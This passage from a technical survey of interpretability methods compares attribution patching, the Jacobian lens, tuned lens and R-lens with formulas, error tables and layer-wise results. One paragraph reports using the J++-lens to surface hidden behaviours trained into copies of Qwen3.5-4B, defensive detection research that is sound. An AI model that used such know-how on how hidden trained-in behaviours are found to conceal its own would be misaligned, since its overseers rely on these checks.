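If error mainly accumulated over the remaining blocks, it should shrink steadily towards the output. Nanda expected attribution patching to work best near the end of a model, and one measurement in GPT-2 Small supports this. Zhang and Wang estimated C, the rate at which the Hessian changes along the patch, and found that its median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. In Gemma-2-2B, however, it was roughly flat across layers. C bounds only the third-order remainder, so it does not directly measure the linear estimate's error.

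The type of component makes a large and consistent difference. These are Zhang and Wang's median relative errors, in percent:

| Component | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M with second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neurons after the activation function | – | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neurons before the activation function | 32.8 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Residual stream | 42.1 | 45.4 | 13.6 |

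The two neuron rows are the cleanest test, because a neuron has the same number of blocks ahead of it before and after its activation function. Patching before the function gives about eight times the error of patching after it. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, which has no blocks after it, the error before the function is still 41 percent, so later blocks can't be the main source of error for these neurons.

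This conflicts with Zhang and Wang's own conclusion that most of the error comes from the later network and not from the curvature at the patched component. They base it partly on a comparison between the curvature of the whole network and the curvature f″(z) of the neuron's activation function, which are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). But the chain rule gives

d²y/dz² = f″(z) · dy/da + f′(z)² · d²y/da²

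where z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) its output. The local contribution is f″(z) multiplied by dy/da, the effect of the neuron's output on the score. Their local estimate leaves out this factor, which varies from neuron to neuron and can be positive or negative. A weak correlation is therefore no surprise, even if the activation function causes most of the error. Their conclusion is more plausible for attention heads and the residual stream, where the patch comes after the component's own computation.

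Component type is partly a proxy for the size of the change. A patch to the residual stream replaces the whole vector at that position, whereas a patch to one head replaces a small part. Zhang and Wang also split the residual stream of GPT-2 Small into about 2,500 active features per layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write activations as sums of a few directions. For patches to single features, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9999 with the true effects at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The gradient is therefore accurate for small changes even in the residual stream, although it does poorly there on whole-vector patches. Gradient times input and the Jacobian lens both multiply by the whole activation, so good results for small changes don't show that their scores predict the effect of removing that activation.

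The error also depends on the task. For the five most important heads in Gemma-2-2B, it is 7 percent for comparing years, 17 percent for indirect object identification and 52 percent for recalling facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 20 percent on the first two tasks and 53 percent on recalling facts. In Pythia-410M, the reliability score is worst in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where much of the computation for indirect object identification takes place.

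Some of the error on facts may not come from linearization. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten steps along the patch still leaves an error of 40.6 percent, and the second-order correction in five steps leaves 40.7 percent. Either method should converge to the true effect with enough steps. The two errors are nearly equal, which suggests that the estimates and the reference values measure slightly different things, unless the score changes too sharply for ten steps to capture.

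Gradients often rank components' effects more reliably than they estimate their sizes, but they can still rank important components too low. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang report Kendall rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 between attribution patching and real patching, where 1 means the same order. One head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moves the head up to 12th.

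The errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components account for 80 percent of the total error, and the estimates for those components err in the same direction on new prompts of the same task. Averaging over prompts therefore leaves much of the error in place. In tests of factual recall, measuring the true effects on a few prompts and using them to correct the averages on others removed 75 to 79 percent of the error.

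## What does a Jacobian averaged over many contexts measure?

The Jacobian lens applies the same matrix to every activation at a given layer, so its scores aren't predictions about the current prompt. What they measure depends on how researchers compute the average.

### Computing the average

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fit the lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. For each sequence, they run the model once and store the residual stream at every layer and position. They then pick one coordinate i of the final residual stream, set its gradient to 1 at all positions at once, and backpropagate. The gradient that arrives at layer l and position t is

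Σ_(t' ≥ t) ∂h_final,t'[i] / ∂h_l,t

The sum starts at t because a token can't affect earlier positions. Averaging this vector over the source positions t gives row i of the prompt's matrix, and averaging the matrices over prompts gives J_l. One backward pass yields row i for every layer, since the gradient passes through them all. At width 4,096, the 1,000 prompts require about 4.1 million backward passes. After that, reading an activation requires only one extra matrix product.

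The formula in the paper averages over later positions, but the published code sums over them, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out. The final normalization cancels any constant factor, so only the relative weights matter. The sum gives every pair of positions the same weight, so earlier tokens count more because more tokens follow them. The code also skips the first 16 positions, which act as attention sinks. These positions have atypical activations, and later tokens attend to them heavily. Skipping them leaves 112 source positions and about 6,300 pairs per sequence.

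Researchers working with open models mostly follow this procedure. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from WikiText-2 and also skips the first 16 positions. Ostrow and colleagues leave out the pairs with t' = t. Their average, like their single-input Jacobians, therefore lacks the identity matrix that skip connections add to the standard lens, so results about the singular values of one version may not hold for the other.

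### Variants and sample size

To compare recipes, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must infer a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, if the prompt asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, the intermediate concept is "Mars". They counted how often the concept appeared among the lens's top k words at any layer, for a range of k. In a second test, they removed the concept's lens direction from the activations and measured how much the output distribution changed.

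They varied several parts of the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The gradient can start from the final residual stream or from the layer before it. The default for this model is the earlier one, because including the last block sometimes added noisy words.
- Attention patterns can respond to the change in the activation or stay fixed.
- The average can include all later positions, only the source position itself, or only strictly later ones.
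- The median can replace the mean, entry by entry.

All the variants gave fairly similar results. Taking the mean and stopping before the last block was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts, and fixing the attention patterns could increase the causal effect. Restricting the kind of text or the positions counted did not meaningfully improve the results.

Sample size also mattered little. With 10 prompts, the lens already found more intermediate concepts than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and using 1,000 brought modest gains. Each prompt contributes thousands of position pairs, so the noise term in r + (1 − r)/N may already be small, though pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. However, the test only checks whether one word ranks high, so scores could level off while the weak directions of the matrix are still mostly noise.

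### Averaged slopes and the best linear predictor

A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation. Yan and colleagues offer a justification for this. Let f(h) be the final residual stream averaged over the present and later positions, treated as a function of the activation h at layer l. The best linear predictor of f(h) minimizes

E‖f(h) − (W h + b)‖²

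and ordinary regression gives the solution

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, b* = E[f(h)] − W* μ

where μ is the mean activation. No derivative appears here. Integration by parts supplies the connection. If p is the probability density of the activations, the average slope of output i with respect to coordinate j is

E[∂f_i/∂h_j] = ∫ (∂f_i/∂h_j) p dh = −∫ f_i (∂p/∂h_j) dh = −E[f_i s_j]

with s = ∇ log p. The boundary term drops out as long as f(h) p(h) goes to zero for very large activations. For a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and therefore

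E[J_f(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = W*

This is a form of Stein's lemma. For Gaussian activations, averaging the local slopes gives exactly the slope of the best straight-line fit.

If f(h) = h³ and h is a standard normal scalar, the slope at h is 3h², which averages 3. The slope from regressing f(h) on h is E[h⁴]/E[h²], which is also 3.

### Curvature, outliers and context

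Even the best line can fit badly. The variance of h³ is 15, and the line 3h accounts for 9 of it, so 40 percent remains unexplained. Yan and colleagues call this the nonlinear error,

ε_lin² = E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − W*(h − μ)‖²

No choice of matrix can reduce it.

The second error arises when activations are not Gaussian, because the averaged Jacobian then generally differs from W*. In the cubic example, suppose that 1 percent of activations come from a normal distribution ten times as wide. The average slope rises from 3 to 6, but the regression slope jumps to 152, because a few extreme points dominate the fit. The general formula for the gap is

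ε_Gau = W* − E[J_f(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

where r(h) = s(h) + Σ⁻¹(h − μ) is zero for a Gaussian distribution. The gap also vanishes if f is linear, whatever the distribution.

Yan and colleagues found that both errors grow with distance from the output in Qwen3-8B, and they suggest that this is why the lens fails in early layers. Some growth is inevitable, because a readout from an earlier layer has more computation to approximate. Their formula for the total error adds ε_lin² to the squared size of ε_Gau, which is correct only if the activation covariance Σ is the identity. In general, the second term has to be tr(ε_Gau Σ ε_Gauᵀ), which gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more.

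Part of the early failure must have another cause. *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* describes a lens that also uses a single linear map per layer and averages in the same way, but applies the three rules of relevance patching in the backward pass. Its early readouts are clearer in most of the models tested, so a linear map can do better at these depths than the averaged Jacobian does.

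Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption itself. Transformer activations have heavy tails, and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The cubic example shows that the two slopes can differ greatly in this situation.

Context also makes the averaged Jacobian differ from the regression slope, in a way that neither error covers. The final residual stream depends on the activations at other positions as well as on h, and those activations are correlated with h because they come from the same text. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from another position and equals h in every text. The derivative with respect to h is 1 because it holds c fixed, but regressing the output on h gives a slope of 2 because h also predicts c. If all the activations are jointly Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian equals the coefficient on h in a regression that includes the other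 positions. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar caveat when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a related method for multi-token words.

The averaged Jacobian is best understood as an average causal effect. It estimates the effect of changing h alone, whereas the best prediction from h also reflects everything that tends to occur with h.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is a predictor of this second kind. It has one affine map per layer, A h + b, and training adjusts A and b until the decoded word probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Training therefore incorporates any correlation that improves the match, whether or not the model uses that correlation.

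In the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. We would expect the Jacobian lens to do better if the averaged Jacobian were close to the best linear predictor in practice. Part of the reason for the poor match is that the lens targets later positions as well as the next token, and that it leaves out the constant b*.

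The constant matters a great deal for prediction. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias b, the readouts became almost the same as those of the logit lens. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore comes from b, which improves the average prediction but carries no information about any particular activation because it is the same for all of them.

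For intermediate concepts, the order reverses. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets of prompts and the tuned lens did worst, although the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. On the planet question, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens already shows "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appears lower down its list in some layers.

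The tuned lens found almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token is a full stop or a line break. It predicts that token correctly, but the prediction gives little information about which concepts the passage evokes in the model.

The Jacobian lens also did better on the causal test. On questions that take several steps, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. But a lens does well on these tests by finding intermediate steps, and a researcher who wants to know how early the answer becomes predictable needs a lens that skips ahead to it.

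### Directions that survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues describe the average in a way that needs no assumption about the distribution of activations. Take a small push along a unit vector v. They write the length of the average effect as a product of three numbers:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

- a(v) is the average length of the effect, over all contexts and later positions.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over later positions within each context.
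- ρ_c(v) is the context coherence defined earlier, the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts.

The leading singular direction of the lens maximizes this product. A direction with a strong effect can still disappear from the average if the effect changes sign between tokens or between texts. The average thus favors slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, over information that changes word by word.

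Ostrow and colleagues tested this by training two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated from three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of eight positions. One variable stands still on average, one moves two steps per token, and one moves four, to the opposite side of the ring. They then fitted a lens to each transformer. As predicted, the lens ranked the variables from slowest to fastest in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

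None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v, so a leading lens direction may account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variation at its layer. This fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that sparse combinations of lens directions explain at most a tenth of the activation variance.

### The rank of an average

Averaging can also create directions that no single context has. Consider two contexts with the Jacobians

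J_1 = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and J_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

The matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have rank one and an infinite condition number, but their average is half the identity, which has rank two and a condition number of 1. Averaging can also lower the rank. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) both have rank two, but their average, diag(1, 0), has rank one.

The effective rank of 6.7 for the Jacobian through all of Llama's blocks therefore doesn't determine the rank of a lens for Llama. If the Jacobian for each context passed on exactly seven directions, and these were unrelated between contexts, 586 contexts would be enough to span all 4,096 dimensions. In the four models that Ostrow and colleagues examined, the leading singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

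Gurnee and colleagues report that, even after averaging, the lens directions in early layers lie mostly in a low-rank subspace and are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens. Any additional directions from individual contexts are evidently too weak or too inconsistent to fill the space.

A high rank doesn't necessarily make the lens faithful at a particular input either. Sampling noise points in all directions, so a lens fitted on few prompts can look better conditioned than the true average. Even the true average can be well conditioned while misdescribing every context. In the example with J_1 and J_2, the lens gives both coordinates the same weight, but in each context one of them has no effect on the output.

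### A few position pairs carry most of the energy

The matrices that go into the average differ greatly in size. Yan and colleagues define the Jacobian energy of a pair of positions as

E_l(t, t') = ‖∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t‖²

In Qwen3-8B, the total energy is largest for early layers, as mean-field theory predicts for gradients. A small share of the pairs accounts for most of it.

The strongest pairs form two patterns. Some lie on or near the diagonal, where t' is close to t, so an activation mainly affects the prediction at its own position or shortly after. Others form horizontal or vertical lines, where one token affects many later positions or one position depends on many earlier tokens. Yan and colleagues call the first pattern short horizons and associate the second with "sparse concepts".

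The architecture alone would produce much of the first pattern. Skip connections carry an activation to the output at its own position, so same-position pairs keep a large Jacobian even when the remaining blocks contribute little. At the last layer, these pairs account for all of the energy, although they make up only 1.8 percent of the roughly 6,300 pairs in a sequence.

Yan and colleagues suspected that the low-energy pairs mostly add noise, so they built lenses from only the strongest pairs. They fitted every version on the same 200 WikiText examples and tested it on the six kinds of task that Gurnee's group used. Their main measure, the intermediate-concept recall rate, is actually the number of combinations of layer and position in a prompt at which the lens's top ten tokens include one for the intermediate concept. Their second measure is the number of consecutive final layers at which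 the lens's top token is the true next token.

| Position pairs in the average | Mean concept recall | Mean next-token run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50 percent by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20 percent | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 10 percent | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1 percent | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20 percent raises mean recall by 18 percent. Recall rises on five of the six tasks, with the largest gain on multilingual prompts, from 40.07 to 48.40. It falls slightly on multi-step questions, from 16.58 to 16.35.

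Keeping only the top 1 percent removes too much. The result is then close to that of a lens built only from same-position pairs, perhaps because those pairs make up much of the top 1 percent. Removing the same-position pairs lowers both measures, so the two patterns don't cleanly separate next-word prediction from concepts. Yan and colleagues had expected a clearer separation and leave the question to future work.

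The recall measure counts hits but doesn't penalize false alarms, which could matter here. A lens that showed "Mars" at every position of every prompt would get a perfect score on the planet question. A fair test would also count how often the lens shows the concept for unrelated prompts. Yan and colleagues tested a single model, give no error bars, and compared the cutoffs on the same tasks that they report. They describe the work as in progress.

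A more elaborate form of filtering, the J++-lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey proposed in 2026, gives some independent support for the idea. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages. The weights can be negative and are fitted to best bring out the intermediate concept on a set of labelled tasks. The backward pass also uses relevance rules.

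Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this lens on a different problem, that of finding hidden behaviours trained into copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They decoded the difference between the weights of the altered and original models into words. Words that named the hidden behaviour ranked higher with the J++-lens than with the ordinary Jacobian lens in 11 of 12 settings. The labelled tasks are unrelated to these behaviours, so the improvement does not come only from fitting the test. It could come from the clusters, the weights or the relevance rules, since the J++-lens changes all three at once.

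Unlike a plain average of Jacobians, a sum whose fitted weights include negative values does not estimate the typical effect of a small change in the activations. The weighted sum is justified because it finds the right words on tasks with known answers. Showing that its directions have the effects its readouts suggest requires separate evidence.

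## At which depths does the Jacobian lens give meaningful readouts?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives meaningful readouts between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. Below that range its word lists are mostly noise, and above it they mostly show the token the model is about to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the layers within the range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

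Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the network. Neighbouring measured layers are about four percentage points apart, so the lower boundary could be anywhere between 33 and 38.

### Layer measurements in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Four statistics of the lens change near both boundaries. One is next-token accuracy, the share of positions where the lens's top words include the model's most likely next token.

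Excess kurtosis shows whether a few words stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. If s is a token's score and m the mean score,

excess kurtosis = E[(s − m)⁴] / (E[(s − m)²])² − 3

Scores that follow a bell curve give a value of 0. If 25 out of 100,000 such scores rise by ten standard deviations, the value increases to about 2.4.

Persistence measures how often the lens's top word at one position is also its top word a few positions later, compared with the same count after shuffling the positions. Without this comparison, a lens that had the same top word at every position would get a perfect score.

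The lens assigns each token a direction, called a lens vector. Dimensionality is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a fixed fraction of the variance across all lens vectors.

| Measurement | Below layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | Above layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero in most layers | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
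| Persistence | Near chance | Highest | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

The change at the upper boundary is easy to see in single readouts. In one test, Sonnet copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the final layers, it instead ranked "edly", the next fragment, first.

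Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens vectors of different layers using centered kernel alignment, which computes the similarity between every pair of tokens' vectors within each layer and then measures how well these similarities match between layers. The layers fell into an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final block. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the researchers measured only 25 layers, and in some other models the transitions were more gradual or the blocks had sub-blocks.

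### The collapse of the early lens vectors

The small dimensionality of the early lens vectors is the conditioning problem in its plainest form. Ignoring the final normalization, the scores that the lens gives to the whole vocabulary are

W_U J_l h = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · h) W_U u_i

Each W_U u_i is a fixed list of scores, one per token, and the activation h only determines how much of each list goes into the readout. If ten singular values are much larger than the rest, the readout at that layer is a mixture of the same ten lists for every prompt.

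Such a mixture would rarely rank the right next token near the top. Its scores would also tend to follow a bell curve, because an arbitrary output direction overlaps slightly with many tokens. The collapse alone could therefore produce the low accuracy and the low kurtosis, even if the early activations encoded many concepts.

For the same reason, the measurements are less independent than they look. Centered kernel alignment in its usual form uses the dot products between lens vectors, and the table of these dot products is

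W_U J_l J_lᵀ W_Uᵀ = W_U U Σ² Uᵀ W_Uᵀ

The input directions v_i no longer appear, and neither do activations from any prompt. The three blocks therefore describe how the singular values and output directions of the averaged Jacobian change with depth. Neither the blocks nor the dimensionality can show whether the model's own representations change at the same depths. Accuracy, kurtosis and persistence do use real activations, but only after they are multiplied by the averaged Jacobian.

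Mean-field theory predicts the direction of the change but not its suddenness. In a random residual network, the number of effective directions grows steadily towards the output. The sudden change could arise in a trained model if a few blocks around a third of the way up have particularly uneven singular values. Averaging over contexts could also cause it, if effects that start below that depth vary so much between contexts that most of them cancel. The second rise in dimensionality fits the theory better, because the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity when almost no blocks remain.

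The Jacobian lens's vectors turn towards those of the logit lens soon after the lower boundary, and the average cosine between the two lenses' vectors for the same token rises from near zero to around 0.7 between layers 38 and 58. Over that range, their top words still mostly differ, and the Jacobian lens begins to reveal intermediate concepts that the logit lens misses. From about layer 62 the logit lens reveals many of the same concepts, and in the final layers the two lenses give almost the same readout. The Jacobian lens is most useful in the lower half of the band, compared with the logit lens, which takes much less compute.

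### Differences within the band

At least for arithmetic, the lens also shows an intermediate result at about the depth where the model uses it. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the results 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. To check this timing without the lens, they averaged activations over many prompts in which a result had its true value, and over many in which it had a different value. They then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 only around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers.

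The lens direction for a word can also represent different things at different depths. Sonnet 4.5 read sentences that implied a concept, such as France in a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. The direction seems to represent the concept in the earlier layers, where the model needs it to avoid naming France, and an intention to say the word in the later layers.

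A researcher who uses the lens at only one "best" layer will miss concepts that it would have found a few layers away. When Sonnet read a long list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read were in the lens's top 25 at some layer in the band, but only one or two were in the top 25 at layer 79.

### Words that are half one country and half another

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the noise below layer 38. The lens may fail there because the averaged Jacobian has to approximate most of the network. Or the early layers may hold nothing the lens could read, because the model needs some depth to turn tokens into concepts it could name.

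To find out whether anything in the model itself changes at this depth, they gave it inputs that do not exist in real text. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

e(α) = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, which makes 640 trials. In each trial they varied α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation h_l(α) at that position in every layer. Its place on the line between the two unmixed activations is

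share = (h_l(α) − h_l(0)) · (h_l(1) − h_l(0)) / ‖h_l(1) − h_l(0)‖²

which is 0 for country B and 1 for country A. The lens plays no part in this calculation.

In early layers, the share rises roughly in proportion to α, so the activation is as mixed as the input. From around layer 38, the share stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly at some threshold. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α must change for the share to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This width would be 0.8 if the response were proportional. It falls steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the transition to abrupt switching is spread over a fifth of the network and starts well before the lens becomes readable.

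In single trials with the most ambiguous mixtures, most shares are close to 0.5 in early layers. About halfway through the network, the shares along the two countries' lens directions are near 0 or 1 in most trials, but many shares in the rest of the activation are still in between. By the middle of the band, the shares in the rest of the activation are also near 0 or 1.

The change near the lower boundary is therefore in the model and not an artifact of the lens. The model's weights also show a change there. Just at the start of the band, the directions that feedforward neurons write to the residual stream interact more strongly with the next layer's attention weights than random directions do, and the effect fades soon afterwards. Neither result shows that the early layers are empty.

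In the experiment, the activation at layer 0 is little more than the embedding of the current token, so an unmixed country is certainly present there, and swapping it for another country changes the later layers completely. Yet in the very first layers the lens ranks neither country highly. A few layers further up, still far below layer 38, it does show the unmixed country. For this simple kind of content, the failure in the very first layers therefore comes from the lens rather than from missing information, and the readouts below the boundary are not all noise.

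The sharp switch also suggests one reason a derivative could miss early content. Suppose the share in a later layer follows a logistic curve centred on α = 0.5 and rises from 10 to 90 percent over a width of 0.2 in α. Exchanging one country for the other changes the share by 1, but the slope at either unmixed country predicts a change of only 0.0004. Real text contains only unmixed tokens, so a lens fitted on it takes all its derivatives from the flat ends of such curves. This is the saturation problem of gradient attribution, and it would mainly hurt readouts from layers below the switch. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the lens does find unmixed countries after a few layers.

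### Early readouts from the R-lens

A better lens could settle part of the question, because a clear and causally relevant readout from an early layer would prove that the layer contained something to read. The R-lens, published in August 2026, modifies the Jacobian lens by applying the three rules of relevance patching to the normalization and feedforward layers. It uses the ordinary gradient for attention.

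The R-lens often gives good readouts in early layers. At the misspelled word "aganst", it ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never shows "against" at that position. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. At "Jordan", in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. Some concepts show up only in early layers. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000.

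The developers picked these examples, so their systematic tests are stronger evidence. In those tests, they used five kinds of prompts with a known unspoken concept: two-step questions, prompts in other languages, passages that evoke a concept, misspellings and rhyming couplets. At each layer, they counted how often the concept was among a lens's top ten words. The R-lens did no better than the Jacobian lens in the smallest ordinary model or in the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only part of its weights for each token. It did better in every other model, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token.

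To test whether the model uses these directions, the developers took 30 two-step questions and removed the intermediate concept's direction from the activation at the second-to-last token. They sampled eight answers to each question. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when removal was limited to the first half of the layers.

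This is good evidence that early layers hold concepts that the model later uses, but it would be stronger with a control for the size of the change. When a direction overlaps more with the activation, ablating it removes more of the activation, and a larger removal does more damage whether or not the direction represents the right concept. Removing an equally large component along a random direction, or along the R-lens direction of an unrelated word, would separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the removal's size.

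The developers also estimated the earliest layer at which a readout could succeed. They trained linear probes (single-layer classifiers) to distinguish ten concepts in one category, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the first layer at which a probe was at least 99 percent accurate on a simple recall question. The R-lens read out the concept at an earlier layer than the Jacobian lens did, and much closer to the probe's layer.

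This comparison is only rough, as the developers say. For landmarks, the R-lens was earlier than the probe, which could not happen if the probe set a true bound. A probe that separates ten athletes may also rely on their names, which are present from the start, rather than on facts such as their sport. A lens also has a harder task than a probe because it has to pick the right word from the entire vocabulary rather than from ten options.

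### Is the R-lens still measuring the model?

One objection to the R-lens is that it no longer uses the model's derivative. The Jacobian lens has a clear meaning because its matrix is the average effect of a very small change. The R-lens's altered backward pass loses that meaning, and with enough freedom to alter it, one could presumably find rules that produce plausible words unrelated to what the model does.

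That guarantee doesn't fully hold for the Jacobian lens either, because the lens applies its derivative to whole activations. On average, relevance patching predicted the effects of large changes better than the gradient did. The removal experiment also tests a large change, and the R-lens directions had the larger effect there. The rules come from earlier work on attribution, so nobody designed them to make these word lists look good.

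The rules may also help by improving the conditioning. Splitting the gradient between the two multiplied branches of a feedforward layer roughly halves the gradient that flows back through that layer, while the skip connection keeps its full strength. Halving a branch divides its relative strength s² by four. If the entire branch were halved, the estimate of 0.37 for Llama's late blocks would drop to about 0.09, and the participation ratio of 16 such random blocks would rise from about 430 to about 1,100. The true gain should be smaller, because attention keeps its full gradient.

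This would make the R-lens better at separating concepts without making it more faithful. A simple test would be to fit an ordinary Jacobian lens with all feedforward gradients halved. If this lens did as well as the R-lens in early layers, better conditioning would be the likely reason.

The R-lens also changes the apparent stages of processing. In Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity analysis shows four to five blocks of layers with the Jacobian lens but only about two to three with the R-lens. The model is the same, so at least some of the block boundaries must depend on the lens.

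### No early gain on an uncertainty task

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested both lenses on a different problem, predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. They collected words that express doubt or certainty and sorted them into four categories, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence. They used the averaged Jacobian to map each word back to a direction at an internal layer. For each category, they then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. A model's uncertainty score is high if its activation at the end-of-reasoning marker lies along the resulting directions.

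For their main results, Braun and colleagues read the score two thirds of the way through each network. At that depth, it ranked a wrong answer above a correct one of similar length about 67 percent of the time in all three models they tested, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score varied considerably across layers and worked best in the middle to late ones, which agrees with the band in Sonnet.

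In Qwen3.5-27B, the R-lens and a Jacobian lens fitted on the same data had very similar curves over depth. The R-lens did not improve on the Jacobian lens in the early layers.

The result limits how far one can generalize from the R-lens's success, but doesn't contradict that success. The marker is the same token in every response, and the early layers may not yet have gathered information about uncertainty from the reasoning before it, in which case no lens could read it there. A misspelled word or the name of a city, by contrast, carries much of the relevant information in the token itself. The score also averages over dozens of words, which might smooth out the errors in single directions that the R-lens corrects. The comparison covers one model and one random seed.

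### The GPT-2 replication

An independent replication on GPT-2 looks far less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. In the small model (124 million parameters), the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. It gave the token a median rank between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens gave it a median rank in the thousands in early layers. In the medium model (355 million parameters), the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses differed by one rank at the other.

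A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and the computed derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is more surprising because it averages over later positions. In the small model, it trailed by about 8 to 9 nats at each of the next five tokens. A difference of 8 nats in log-probability is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest token to 7.3 at the farthest. These gaps are all smaller than those in the small model, although the replication presents the result as a disadvantage that grows with scale.

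The mean rank in the early layers depended heavily on which positions were included in the average. It was 8,320 with every position included, 1,937 without the first 16 positions of each sequence, and 408 without the first 32. These early positions act as attention sinks, and a few extreme Jacobians from them may dominate the average. The rank was still falling quickly when 32 positions were left out, so the fit had probably not settled. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little.

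Average rank can be a misleading measure of a readout. In one attempt to improve the Jacobian lens, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries gave it the best rank at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens came first across all 60 prompts, and all of them were commas, spaces and similar filler. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a readout that barely distinguishes between prompts can still get a good average rank.

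The replication is weak evidence against using the lens to find concepts. It tested predictions of next and future tokens rather than unspoken intermediate concepts, and the Jacobian lens was a poor next-token predictor in Sonnet too. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and models this small may have few intermediate concepts to find. The replication does show that inserting the averaged Jacobian doesn't always improve on the logit lens, and that a poor choice of positions can ruin the fit.

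### Larger open models

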